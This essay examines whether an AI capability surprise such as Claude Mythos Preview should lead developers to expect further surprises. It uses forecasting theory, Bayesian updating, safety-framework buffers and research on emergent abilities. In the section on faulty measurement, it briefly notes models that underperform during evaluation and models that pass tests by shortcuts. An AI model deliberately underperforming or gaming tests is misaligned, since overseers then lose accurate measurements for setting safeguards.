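# Should one capability surprise make AI developers expect further surprises?

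## What a capability surprise is and what it might show

AI developers build large models in succession. Each model takes months to train, and work on the next usually begins before the last is released to the public. Developers forecast how capable a new model will be because spending, product plans and safety precautions depend on the forecast. Sometimes the finished model is far more capable than forecast. This happened to Anthropic, a leading developer, in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared to score above the trend of its predecessors.

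The developer then has to decide what to expect of the next model, which is already in training. It may treat the miss as a one-off, as the start of a faster trend, or as a sign that its forecasts are less reliable than it thought. It may finish its safeguards too late if it dismisses the miss, or hold back a useful model for months if it overreacts to a fluke.

### A surprise exists only relative to a forecast

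A *forecasting miss* is an outcome outside the stated or implied range of a forecast, in either direction. A *capability surprise* occurs when a model's performance falls far outside the range that its developer or outside forecasters predicted. The performance can be worse than predicted, but the term used alone means that it was better.

The definition needs a range of expected scores, and sometimes a forecaster supplies one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces a 2021 forecast for MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, which put most of its probability on a best score between 5 and 20 per cent by June 2022. A score of 18 per cent would have been a large advance but not a surprise. More often nobody writes the range down. When the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, leading mathematicians described its problems as their best guesses at what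 would stump AI, which implied that scores would stay low for some time. Within months OpenAI's model o3 raised the best result from 2 to 25 per cent. Whether that was a surprise, and how large, depends on the range one infers from the mathematicians' description.

Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that a model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as the developer adds parameters, data or computing power. Loss follows a power law. It is roughly proportional to computing power raised to a small negative exponent, so the points form a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. A developer can fit that line to small models and extend it to predict the loss of a larger model before training it.

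The line predicts loss, though, which is only a partial guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large body of text. That forecast does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. So a forecast can fail in predicting loss from computing power or in predicting ability from loss, and the second prediction is much less reliable.

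A *lineage* is a series of models from one developer that share methods, data and staff. If the forecast for one model failed because of something the whole lineage shares, the forecast for the next model may have the same fault.

### Four sources of surprise

**Faster underlying progress.** The developer may be getting better at building models, through more computing power, better algorithms or more productive researchers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gives OpenAI's record of perplexity, a measure equivalent to loss, for its models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) shows a fit of two straight segments to those points. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The steeper segment covers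 less than a year, a short period from which to infer a lasting change.

Progress can also speed up in a part of training that the forecast leaves out. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and anyone forecasting from pretraining loss alone would have missed that gain.

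Whether faster progress continues with the next model depends on whether its cause persists. A better training method carries over to later models, but the effect of a single unusually large training run may not. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, raises the possibility that extra computing power produced the jump, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. Even a developer with full access to its own records may struggle to identify the cause. The evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and found, according to AP (2026), that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers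 at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

A particular skill can improve suddenly while general progress stays exactly on trend. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. Any single task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average moves smoothly. The paper compares this to daily weather, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

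A surprise of this sort gives little reason to raise the general forecast for the next model. It does give reason to expect that some other skill will improve suddenly at some point, but it doesn't show which one. This is awkward for safety, because the danger comes from specific skills.

A capability surprise might reveal an ability that earlier tests did not draw out. A model's score depends on the tools, instructions and computing power that testers give it. Researchers use the term *elicitation* for getting a model to show its full ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration. It also cites METR's finding that, on some tasks in which models act as agents, better elicitation made much more difference than switching to another model version.

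The largest controlled comparison is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with far larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, than published tests usually allow. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased FrontierMath scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though the test used only 12 problems and results varied widely between models. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, also rose by about 12 points. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, barely rose because testers already run it with generous budgets.

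If the surprise came from a better test, older models may have had the ability too. Rerunning them under that test would show whether they did. If so, the apparent jump would shrink and the whole trend line would move up. The forecast for the next model should then rise by about the same amount, with no change in the rate of progress. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually make better use of large budgets, so tests with a fixed small budget can understate each generation's ability by more than the last. A developer that keeps its old tests should then expect to underestimate the next model as well.

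A surprise may come from **faulty measurement**, where the score itself is wrong. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the model may have found a shortcut. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes multiple-choice tests that models can pass by such shortcuts, which inflates their scores. It also describes models that underperform during evaluation, which makes their scores too low and can lead to a later surprise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, after which a score no longer separates a good model from a much better one.

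An inflated score is a reason to put less trust in the next measurement and in any forecast based on earlier measurements, but it is not evidence about the next model's ability.

In practice, surprises have mixed causes. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real gain in writing attacks on known software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. But a simultaneous spike in newly discovered flaws may be largely due to higher spending and to skill that earlier models already had.

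### What the developer might conclude

Suppose three successive models in a lineage score 100, 105 and 110 on some general index. The developer forecasts 115 for the fourth, with a 90 per cent range of 110 to 120. The model scores 123. What should the developer forecast for the fifth?

If the miss was chance or a measurement error, the old trend line still holds and the answer is 120. If a later model lands on that line, it is a *return to trend*. Claude Opus 4.7 returned to trend after Mythos Preview, according to the Anthropic assessment quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Chance is worth considering because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses a 90 per cent range one time in ten. Over ten independent forecasts, the probability of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, so a developer that tracks dozens of benchmarks will see misses often.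 Still, eight points is far outside a range of five, and chance becomes a less plausible explanation as the miss grows.

If the surprise was a *level jump*, a one-time gain after which progress continues at the old rate, the forecast for the fifth model is 128. If it was a *slope change*, a lasting change in the rate of progress, the next step will be 13 points like the last one, and the forecast is 136.

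The developer may also conclude that it does not know how models of this kind behave. It might then forecast 128 and widen the range from five points to ten or more. Its next error could be in either direction. If it raises its forecast to 136 and the next result returns to trend, it will have missed again, this time because the result was 16 points lower than forecast.

All of these readings fit the four scores equally well. The fifth score would start to show which is right, but the developer must choose its precautions before that score exists, so it has to rely on other evidence, such as what changed in training and how older models do on the new tests.

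### More capability and more surprise are different conclusions

Expecting more capability means raising the central estimate of a forecast, while expecting more surprise means allowing for results further from the updated estimate. A developer can have good reason to do either without the other.

In the slope-change example, if the lineage gains 13 points per model from now on, the next scores will be 136 and 149. A developer that adopts the new rate forecasts both correctly and is never surprised, however fast its models improve. A developer that instead treats each jump as a one-time gain forecasts 128 and then 141, missing by eight points both times. Since progress is the same in both cases, the second developer is repeatedly surprised because it revises its forecasts too little.

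In the opposite case, the developer discovers that its benchmark gives erratic scores. It then has good reason to widen the range, but the centre stays at 120 because erratic scores are no reason to expect the next model to be any stronger than the old trend implied.

Capability surprises cluster if they follow one another more often than they would if each were independent of the last. If developers' 90 per cent forecast ranges are well calibrated, a result should fall outside its range one time in ten, even when the previous result did too. A rate well above that after a miss would show that developers fail to learn enough from the first miss, or that whatever caused it also makes the next model harder to predict. A run of impressive models would not show clustering, since forecasters may have predicted all of them.

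### How safety frameworks depend on forecasts

The difference matters in practice because of how developers organise their precautions. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking model capabilities to safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe its core as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons, the developer will apply tighter security, deployment controls and monitoring. A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards.

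Such a policy needs forecasts because real tests are slow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that large trials of how much a model helps people do harm can take months, while new models appear far more often. It proposes estimating each new version's effect from its scores on cheap benchmarks and keeping human trials for spot checks and for cases where the estimate passes a set level. Forecasts would then replace measurements most of the time.

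Frameworks handle the gaps between tests with two quantities. The *evaluation interval* is the time, or the growth in training, allowed between full rounds of dangerous-capability tests. The *buffer* is the margin kept between a model's measured ability and the threshold, so that the model does not cross the threshold between tests. In the simplest case the two are connected by

B ≥ g × t + e

where B is the buffer, g the expected growth in ability per month, t the interval in months and e an allowance for error in both the measurement and the forecast. Expecting more capability raises g. Expecting more surprise raises e. In either case the developer needs a larger buffer or a shorter interval.

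Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 100 points on a test of hacking skill and tests every six months. It expects scores to rise by 2 points a month and allows 3 points for error, so it keeps a buffer of 15 and plans to add safeguards at a score of 85. In January its model scores 84, and the developer adds no safeguards. Scores then rise by 3 points a month. The developer's models cross the threshold around 10 June, but it doesn't find out until it tests again in July, when the score is 102. By then it has had a model above the threshold for about three weeks, with safeguards meant for one below it.

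The same thing could have happened without any acceleration. If growth had been 2 points a month as expected, but poor elicitation had hidden 5 points of ability in January, true ability would have started at 89 and passed 100 in mid-June. The remedy in that case would have been a larger allowance for error rather than a better growth forecast.

Developers have reason to adjust these quantities before any model reaches a threshold. For example, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google tested more often and sped up work on safeguards after a significant increase in Gemini 2.5 Pro's hacking ability, although the model had not reached the critical level. But the numbers behind such decisions are seldom public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 10 per cent for its policy on evaluation frequency, because the policy mentions a safety buffer but does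 not explain the buffer or what determines how often tests take place. The allowance for error is probably the hardest part to set, since it requires a record of past forecasts checked against outcomes, which Sarma and colleagues find that forecasting of advanced AI largely lacks.

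## How probability theory says to update after a miss

If a developer's last three forecasts were too low, and the fourth was predictably too low as well, the developer left information unused. Nordhaus (1987) built a test on this idea in *Forecasting Efficiency*. He called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. Nobody can predict the error of such a forecast from earlier errors. When forecasts are efficient, one surprise is no reason to expect another, because the forecaster has already taken the first into account.

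### Testing whether a forecaster has used what it knows

Nordhaus studied repeated forecasts of a single outcome. A developer might predict in January, April and July how a model due in December will score. Each change is a *revision*, the later forecast minus the earlier one. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, write the requirement as

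E[Qₙ₊₁ | Q₁, …, Qₙ] = Qₙ

where Q₁ to Qₙ are the forecasts so far. In words, the forecaster's best guess at its own next forecast is its current one. It follows that revisions average zero and are uncorrelated with one another. If a rise in April made a further rise in July likely, the forecaster should have made both in April. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and in 50 of them the revisions were positively correlated. The forecasters tended to approach the right answer in several steps in the same direction.

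A developer also forecasts a succession of different models, and it can check these forecasts together by noting the percentile of each forecast distribution at which the result fell. Wilkinson and Ferro explain that if every forecast makes full use of the earlier results, these percentiles are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 100. A run of results near the 95th percentile means that the developer keeps forecasting too little progress. If results fall near both the 2nd and the 98th percentiles, with few in the middle, the forecasts are centred correctly but have too narrow a range. The check requires a collection of forecasts, and a developer that has just had its first surprise has very few.

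### What under-reaction looks like

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, measure how far forecasters fall short of a full response to news. They fit the equation

outcome − current forecast = c + β × (current forecast − previous forecast) + noise

If β is zero, revisions do not help predict errors. A positive β means the outcome tends to be higher than the revised forecast after an upward revision, so the forecasters moved in the right direction but not far enough. A negative β means they moved too far.

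Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a β of 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50, for professional forecasters' average prediction of US inflation between 1969 and 2010. When the average forecast rose by 1 point, inflation came out, on average, 1.23 points above the new forecast. The forecast should have risen by 2.23 points, so the forecasters gave new information about 45 per cent of the weight it deserved. If a developer underreacted to the same degree and raised its forecast of the next model's score from 115 to 118 after a surprise, the best estimate of the score would be 118 + 1.23 × 3, or about 121.7.

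A positive β has several possible explanations. Forecasters may update only occasionally. If that is the whole explanation, they update every six to seven months on average. They may also see only noisy signals, or dislike contradicting what they told clients last quarter. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that a penalty for revising forecasts produces the same equation.

Applying the figure of 1.23 to an AI developer would be a mistake, because a single developer is more like an individual forecaster than an average of forecasters. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) examined 22 series of economic and financial forecasts and found that individual forecasters typically over-react, even though the average of their forecasts under-reacts. They explain this by proposing that each forecaster responds too strongly to their own information and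 not at all to what the others know.

The coefficient also changes with the period. Hajdini and Kurmann (2024), in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, get 1.01 for inflation from 1970 to 2019 but only 0.11 if they start in 1983. Tabor, in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, reports estimates, made with Roman Frydman, of 1.117 for the 1970s and 0.072 for 1980 to 2019. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found little under-reaction just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a shock that no forecaster could overlook. A capability surprise that the whole company is talking about may resemble that shock more than it resembles a slow drift in prices.

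A careful forecaster can still make predictable errors. Suppose that each new model has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 5 points and a 20 per cent chance of gaining 10. The correct average forecast is 6. There is about a one in six chance (0.8⁸) that eight models in a row gain 5, which would make the forecast a point too high every time. Economists call this a peso problem. In the early 1970s traders priced in a devaluation of the Mexican peso, and they looked wrong for years until it lost almost half its value in 1976. Hajdini and Kurmann show that shifts of this kind can make fully informed, rational forecasters appear to under-react in some periods and over-react in others.

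### The direction of an update can be predictable

The efficiency condition allows a forecaster to know the likely direction of their next update, but the average update, counting rises as positive and falls as negative, must be zero. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99 per cent sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They should be 99 per cent sure that their confidence is about to rise. It will probably rise by one point, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it will fall by 99, so the average change is zero. This is a counterexample to a stronger rule that people sometimes confuse with the efficiency condition, which is that nobody should be able to predict which way their own beliefs will move.

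Carlsmith applies this to people who become much more worried about AI each time they see a new model. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50 per cent if it is and 10 per cent if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 per cent. If they say 18 per cent now but expect to jump to 50 when they see the model, their beliefs are inconsistent. The same is true of a developer that raises its forecasts after every launch and could have predicted that it would.

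The chance that a probability will later grow x-fold cannot exceed 1/x. A developer that puts 2 per cent on its next model crossing a capability threshold should therefore be at least 90 per cent sure that evidence will never justify raising that estimate to 20 per cent.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) relies on another consequence, which can be used to check a whole record of probabilities. On average, the squared changes in a rational person's beliefs add up to the reduction in their uncertainty, measured as p × (1 − p). In the election example, both come to 0.0099. A forecaster whose probabilities swing back and forth without settling is probably reacting to noise.

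A miss can still be a reason to change a forecast. The rules constrain forecasts made after the forecaster has learned from the miss, and how much there is to learn depends on what the forecaster didn't know beforehand. That might include how often surprises happen, how fast the lineage improves, or how widely results scatter.

### An unknown rate of surprises

Suppose a developer has released eight models without a surprise and has no idea how often surprises occur. It treats every rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset. If the rate is p, the chance of eight quiet releases is (1 − p)⁸. Scaling this so that the total probability is 1 gives a density of 9(1 − p)⁸. The chance that the ninth release is a surprise is the average of p under that density:

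∫ p × 9(1 − p)⁸ dp = 9 × 1/90 = 1/10

The ninth model then turns out to be a surprise. The developer multiplies the density by p and rescales it, which gives 90p(1 − p)⁸. The chance of a surprise at the tenth release is now

∫ p × 90p(1 − p)⁸ dp = 90 × 2/990 = 2/11, or about 18 per cent

Laplace's rule of succession gives the same answers without the calculus. After s surprises in n releases, the chance of a surprise in the next release is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

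One surprise has nearly doubled the estimate, although it did nothing to cause another. A developer that already knew the true rate was 10 per cent would have kept its estimate there. The figures also satisfy Carlsmith's condition. Before the ninth release, there was a 90 per cent chance that the estimate would fall to 1/11 and a 10 per cent chance that it would rise to 2/11. The average of those two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 1/10, the same as the estimate before the release.

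The 18 per cent figure assumes that the developer keeps setting its ranges as before. If it meant the ranges to contain 90 per cent of results, it should widen them until the expected miss rate is back at 10 per cent. The miss rate doesn't indicate the size or direction of the next error, so it is no reason to forecast a stronger model.

### An unknown slope

The developer may instead be unsure how much each model gains, on average, over the one before. It expects 5 points, but the true average is 5 + d, where d could be positive or negative. The developer's uncertainty about d follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each model's gain also varies by chance around the true average, with a standard deviation of 2.

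The next model gains 8 points, 3 more than forecast. Part of the excess may be a higher slope and part may be chance. The share to credit to the slope is

1² / (1² + 2²) = 1/5

so the estimate of d rises by 3/5, or 0.6, and the developer now forecasts a gain of 5.6. This fraction is the weight on new information that Coibion and Gorodnichenko call the Kalman gain.

The next model also gains 8 points, which is 3 above the original forecast but only 2.4 above the revised one. The first result reduced the variance of d from 1 to 0.8, so the new share is 0.8/(0.8 + 4), or 1/6. The estimate rises by another 2.4/6 = 0.4, so the total revision is 1.0 and the forecast is now 6.

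The expected error after each revision is zero. After raising its forecast to 5.6, the developer should consider the next gain equally likely to fall above or below that figure. A forecast of 5 would be too low by 0.6 on average, and a forecast of 8 would be too high by 2.4.

The first surprise makes another large gain more likely, but it doesn't make another large forecast error more likely. Before the surprise, the chance that a gain would beat a forecast of 5 by more than 3 points was 9.0 per cent. Afterwards, the chance of another gain above 8 is 13.7 per cent. But the chance of beating the *revised* forecast by more than 3 points has fallen slightly, to 8.5 per cent, because the developer now knows the slope a little better.

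In the earlier example, a model scored 123 against a forecast of 115, a miss of 8. If the score was genuine, applying the same share gives a forecast of 123 + 5 + 8/5, or 129.6, for the next model. That is much closer to the 128 implied by a level jump than to the 136 implied by a full slope change.

The expected error is zero only when averaged over all the slopes the developer thought possible. If the true slope is far from the developer's initial estimate, the developer can be wrong in the same direction for a long time. Suppose d is really 3. After n results, the developer has on average corrected for n/(n + 4) of the difference, which leaves an expected error of 12/(n + 4). The expected error is 2.4 points after one model, 1.5 after four, and still 1 after eight, even though the developer has applied the correct formula every time.

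Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, find the same thing on a larger scale. They simulated rational forecasters who use the right kind of statistical model for interest rates but start out believing that rates return to normal faster than they do. The forecasters' errors run in the same direction for decades, and their beliefs are still far from the truth after 70 years of data. Forecasters who start out believing that rates return to normal more slowly than they do over-react instead.

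A very large surprise can deserve a smaller revision than a moderate one. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar, 2022) examined 63,601 analysts' forecasts of company sales and found that the analysts reacted too little to ordinary news and too much to extreme news. This is probably because lasting changes in a company's growth are moderate, while temporary shocks are occasionally enormous, so an extreme result is more likely to be temporary.

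Allowing for such shocks greatly changes the slope calculation for large misses. Suppose the chance variation usually has a standard deviation of 2, but 10 for one model in ten, perhaps because of an unusually large training run or a leaked test. An excess of 3 points then raises the forecast by 0.57, close to the 0.6 that the simple formula gives. An excess of 12 raises it by only 0.12, compared with 2.4 under the simple formula.

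People seem to find this kind of judgement hard. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* describes a tendency to infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. Even a startling score can be weak evidence about the slope.

### An unknown spread

In the slope calculation, the developer becomes more certain after every result, even one far from its forecast, because the calculation treats the amount of chance variation as known. A developer that has just missed badly may doubt that it knows this amount.

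Suppose a developer's forecast errors are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in a calm state and 3 in a turbulent state. The developer starts out 90 per cent confident that the state is calm. The next result misses the forecast by 3 points.

An error of 3 has a probability density of 0.0044 in the calm state and 0.0807 in the turbulent one. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives

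calm: 0.9 × 0.0044 = 0.0040

turbulent: 0.1 × 0.0807 = 0.0081

The probability of the turbulent state is therefore 0.0081/(0.0040 + 0.0081), or 67 per cent.

In the calm state the chance of an error beyond 3 points in either direction is 0.27 per cent, and in the turbulent state it is 31.7 per cent. Before the miss, the overall chance was

0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 31.7 = 3.4 per cent

and after it the chance is

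0.33 × 0.27 + 0.67 × 31.7 = 21 per cent

Half of these errors would be upward, so the chance of another upward miss beyond 3 rises from 1.7 to 10.7 per cent. The chance of a downward miss beyond 3 rises by the same amount, and the central forecast does not change.

Financial markets show a similar pattern. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that returns can be uncorrelated from one period to the next while their volatility still clusters. A large move makes another large move more likely, but it doesn't help predict whether the next one will be up or down.

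The 21 per cent figure assumes that the state lasts until the next release. If there is an even chance that the state ends and the developer returns to its starting odds, the figure drops to about 12 per cent. Accurate forecasts also lower it, but slowly. One result exactly on forecast lowers the probability of turbulence from 67 to 40 per cent, a second lowers it to 18, and a third takes it below the original 10.

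### When one surprise causes the next

In all three calculations a surprise reveals something that was already true. It might also make another surprise more likely by its own effects. Earthquakes are the standard example. A large earthquake shifts stress onto nearby faults, which sets off aftershocks, and those can set off aftershocks of their own. The rate is highest immediately after the main shock and then dies away. Statisticians call a process of this kind *self-exciting*, and in its simplest form the rate is

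background rate + the sum, over past events, of a × e^(−b × time since the event)

where a is the boost that each event gives to the rate and b sets how quickly the boost fades.

Suppose surprises arrive at a background rate of 0.05 a month. Each one initially raises the rate by a = 0.1 a month, and this boost decays at a rate of b = 0.2 a month, shrinking to about 37 per cent of its size every five months. A surprise then directly causes a/b, or 0.5, further surprises on average. Those cause 0.25 more, and so on, for an average total of two including the original. After a long quiet spell, the chance of at least one surprise in the next six months is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 per cent. Just after a surprise, the expected number of background surprises and direct follow-ups in that period is 0.65 instead of 0.3, which raises the chance to 48 per cent. If a/b exceeded 1, a chain of surprises might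 never die out.

A new AI training method could trigger further surprises, as an earthquake triggers aftershocks. Developers rarely get everything out of a method the first time they use it. Reinforcement learning, for example, accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, and a developer that has seen it work can extend it to more tasks and larger budgets. The surprises would taper off as the easy gains ran out, and some might come from rival developers that copied the method.

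AI systems that speed up research could do the same. A surprisingly strong model helps its developer build the next one sooner, and that model helps even more with the one after it. Here the boost need not fade, because each stronger model can renew it. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is consistent with such a loop, but it does not show that any one surprise led to another.

Some surprises may have the opposite effect. If a developer puts a year's worth of planned improvements into a single model, that model will beat its forecast and the next may fall short of its own. Nobody can tell from first principles which effect is stronger.

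Even when surprising progress leads to more progress, the later gains need not be surprises. Seismologists, for example, publish forecasts of aftershocks. A developer that understood how one gain leads to others would raise its forecast after a surprise. It would also widen its range, since the number of later gains, like the number of aftershocks, could vary greatly from case to case.

A causal chain is hard to tell from a hidden condition by dates alone. Three surprises in a year might mean that each led to the next, or that the rate was high all along. A handful of releases is too little data to show which, so the developer has to look at how the models were made. The second surprise is evidence of a chain if it came from a method introduced with the first, or from research that the first model carried out.

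### When the true explanation is not on the list

The calculations so far compare only explanations that the developer wrote down in advance. Any explanation left out has a starting probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. *Memo on the grain of truth problem* illustrates this difficulty with examples from the history of thinking about AI. Eric Drexler, for instance, expected in 2019 that many specialised AI systems would trade services with one another, but large language models turned out to be generalists.

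The formula can give a misleadingly confident answer when every state it considers explains the miss poorly. Suppose the developer with calm and turbulent states misses by 10 points instead of 3. The formula makes the turbulent state almost certain, because a miss that large is practically impossible in the calm state. But errors that large occur less than once in a thousand releases even in the turbulent state, which is favored only because the one alternative fits even worse.

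A developer can catch this by calculating how probable the result was under all its explanations together. For a miss of 10 points or more, that probability is about one in 12,000, which is a strong reason to doubt the list of explanations. The developer can also reserve some probability for an unknown cause. Suppose it gives 1 per cent to a cause that could produce any error between −50 and +50 points with equal chance. After a miss of 3 points, the probability of the unknown cause is still about 1 per cent, but after a miss of 10 points it is 66 per cent.

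That 66 per cent gives the developer little help in forecasting the next model, since an unknown cause can't be used to predict anything specific. It is a reason to investigate and, in the meantime, to use a much wider forecast range. The memo suggests watching events closely for new hypotheses and preparing to act fast when something unforeseen happens. It acknowledges that every remedy has drawbacks and that none solves the problem.

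Economists disagree about how much forecasters can learn from past changes. Hajdini and Kurmann assume a fixed set of conditions that come and go, so a forecaster with enough data could learn how often each one occurs. Tabor and Frydman argue that some changes never repeat, and that nobody can give them probabilities beforehand. AI development probably involves both kinds of change. Developers have seen training runs grow and benchmarks fail many times, but they have much less experience of AI systems that do a large share of the research.

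### How far the answers depend on priors

The starting probabilities in these calculations, known as *priors*, are assumptions. The table shows how the results change when the priors change. Every case uses the same surprise as the worked calculation and the same standard deviation of 2 for chance variation around the slope.

| Quantity | Prior | Before the surprise | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
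| Chance that the next release is a surprise | Every rate equally likely | 10% | 18% |
| | Average rate 10%, with the weight of 10 past releases | 5.6% | 10.5% |
| | Average rate 10%, with the weight of 100 past releases | 9.3% | 10.1% |
| Change in the forecast gain, in points | Slope uncertain by 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| | Slope uncertain by 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| | Slope uncertain by 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Chance of a miss beyond 3 in either direction | 1% chance of turbulence | 0.6% | 5% |
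| | 10% chance of turbulence | 3.4% | 21% |
| | 30% chance of turbulence | 9.7% | 28% |

The prior that treats every rate as equally likely implies a 50 per cent chance of a surprise at the first release. A developer that publishes 90 per cent ranges presumably doesn't believe that. If it starts from an average rate of 10 per cent and gives that figure the weight of ten past releases, it ends at 10.5 per cent instead of 18. The surprise still nearly doubles the estimate it held just before. If it gives the prior the weight of a hundred releases, the surprise hardly changes the estimate.

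The developer that was most confident of calm raises its estimate for turbulence by the largest proportion, from 0.6 to 5 per cent, but still ends with the lowest estimate. Two developers could follow the same rules and see the same miss, yet one could put the chance of another miss at 5 per cent and the other at 28 per cent.

More data would eventually make them agree, but a lineage produces only a few releases a year, and its methods may change before enough data accumulates. Starting with no opinion may not help either. Farmer and colleagues found that completely flat priors would not have appreciably reduced their forecasters' errors. A developer can do better by basing its priors on a longer record, such as how often new abilities have appeared suddenly in other families of models, or how often large advances in other technologies have come close together.

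## Experiments on abilities that appear suddenly

A developer trains its largest model only once, so it cannot tell whether a sudden new ability was bound to appear or did so by chance. With small models, researchers can repeat training hundreds of times, change one thing at a time and record when each ability appears. Their experiments show several ways that one sudden new ability can bring others with it.

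### Emergent abilities and the scoring dispute

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and gives dozens of examples. GPT-3 models improved sharply at arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² training operations, and Google's LaMDA models did so at about 10²³. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but used about eight times the computing power, later did better than guessing.

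Five of the abilities on their list first appear in the largest GPT-3 model, which used more than ten times the computing power of the next model down. Any abilities that became learnable within that gap, related or not, would first show up in the same model, so this apparent cluster doesn't show that the five are connected. A developer that takes a large step in computing power should therefore expect several new abilities at once.

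In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and the test gives credit only when all L steps are right, the score is roughly p^L. This assumes that errors are independent, which is only approximately true. The table applies the formula to three successive models, each making a quarter as many errors per step as the one before.

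| Accuracy per step | 5-step task | 10-step task | 40-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 13% |
| 98.75% | 94% | 88% | 60% |

The score on the ten-step task jumps from 11 to 60 per cent with the second model, and the score on the forty-step task jumps from 13 to 60 per cent with the third. A forecaster who tracks accuracy per step could predict both jumps, because the underlying improvement is perfectly regular, but one who looks only at the final scores may be surprised twice in a row. The GPT-3 family fits this pattern, since the ability to do three-digit sums emerged in the 13-billion-parameter model and the ability to do four- and five-digit sums emerged in the 175-billion-parameter one.

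Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jumps became smooth curves. They also tested the smaller models on many more sums and found that these models could already get a few right.

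Other researchers dispute how much this explanation covers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer, which can change by any amount, and still found a tipping point on two large multiple-choice exams. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, object that some smooth scores are misleading. For example, counting wrong digits makes 22 and 11 equally good answers to 10 + 11, although 22 is much closer to 21.

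A jump in performance can matter for safety even if it results from how the task is scored. A ten-step cyberattack succeeds only if every step does, so a model that completes it 60 per cent of the time is much more dangerous than one that completes it 11 per cent of the time.

### The part played by luck

A training run's random *seed* determines the model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, using 200 seeds at each of several model sizes. The smallest models all failed. Above a minimum size, the runs split into high-scoring and low-scoring clusters, and the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model at each size could have seen a sudden jump, at a size that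 depended on the seed.

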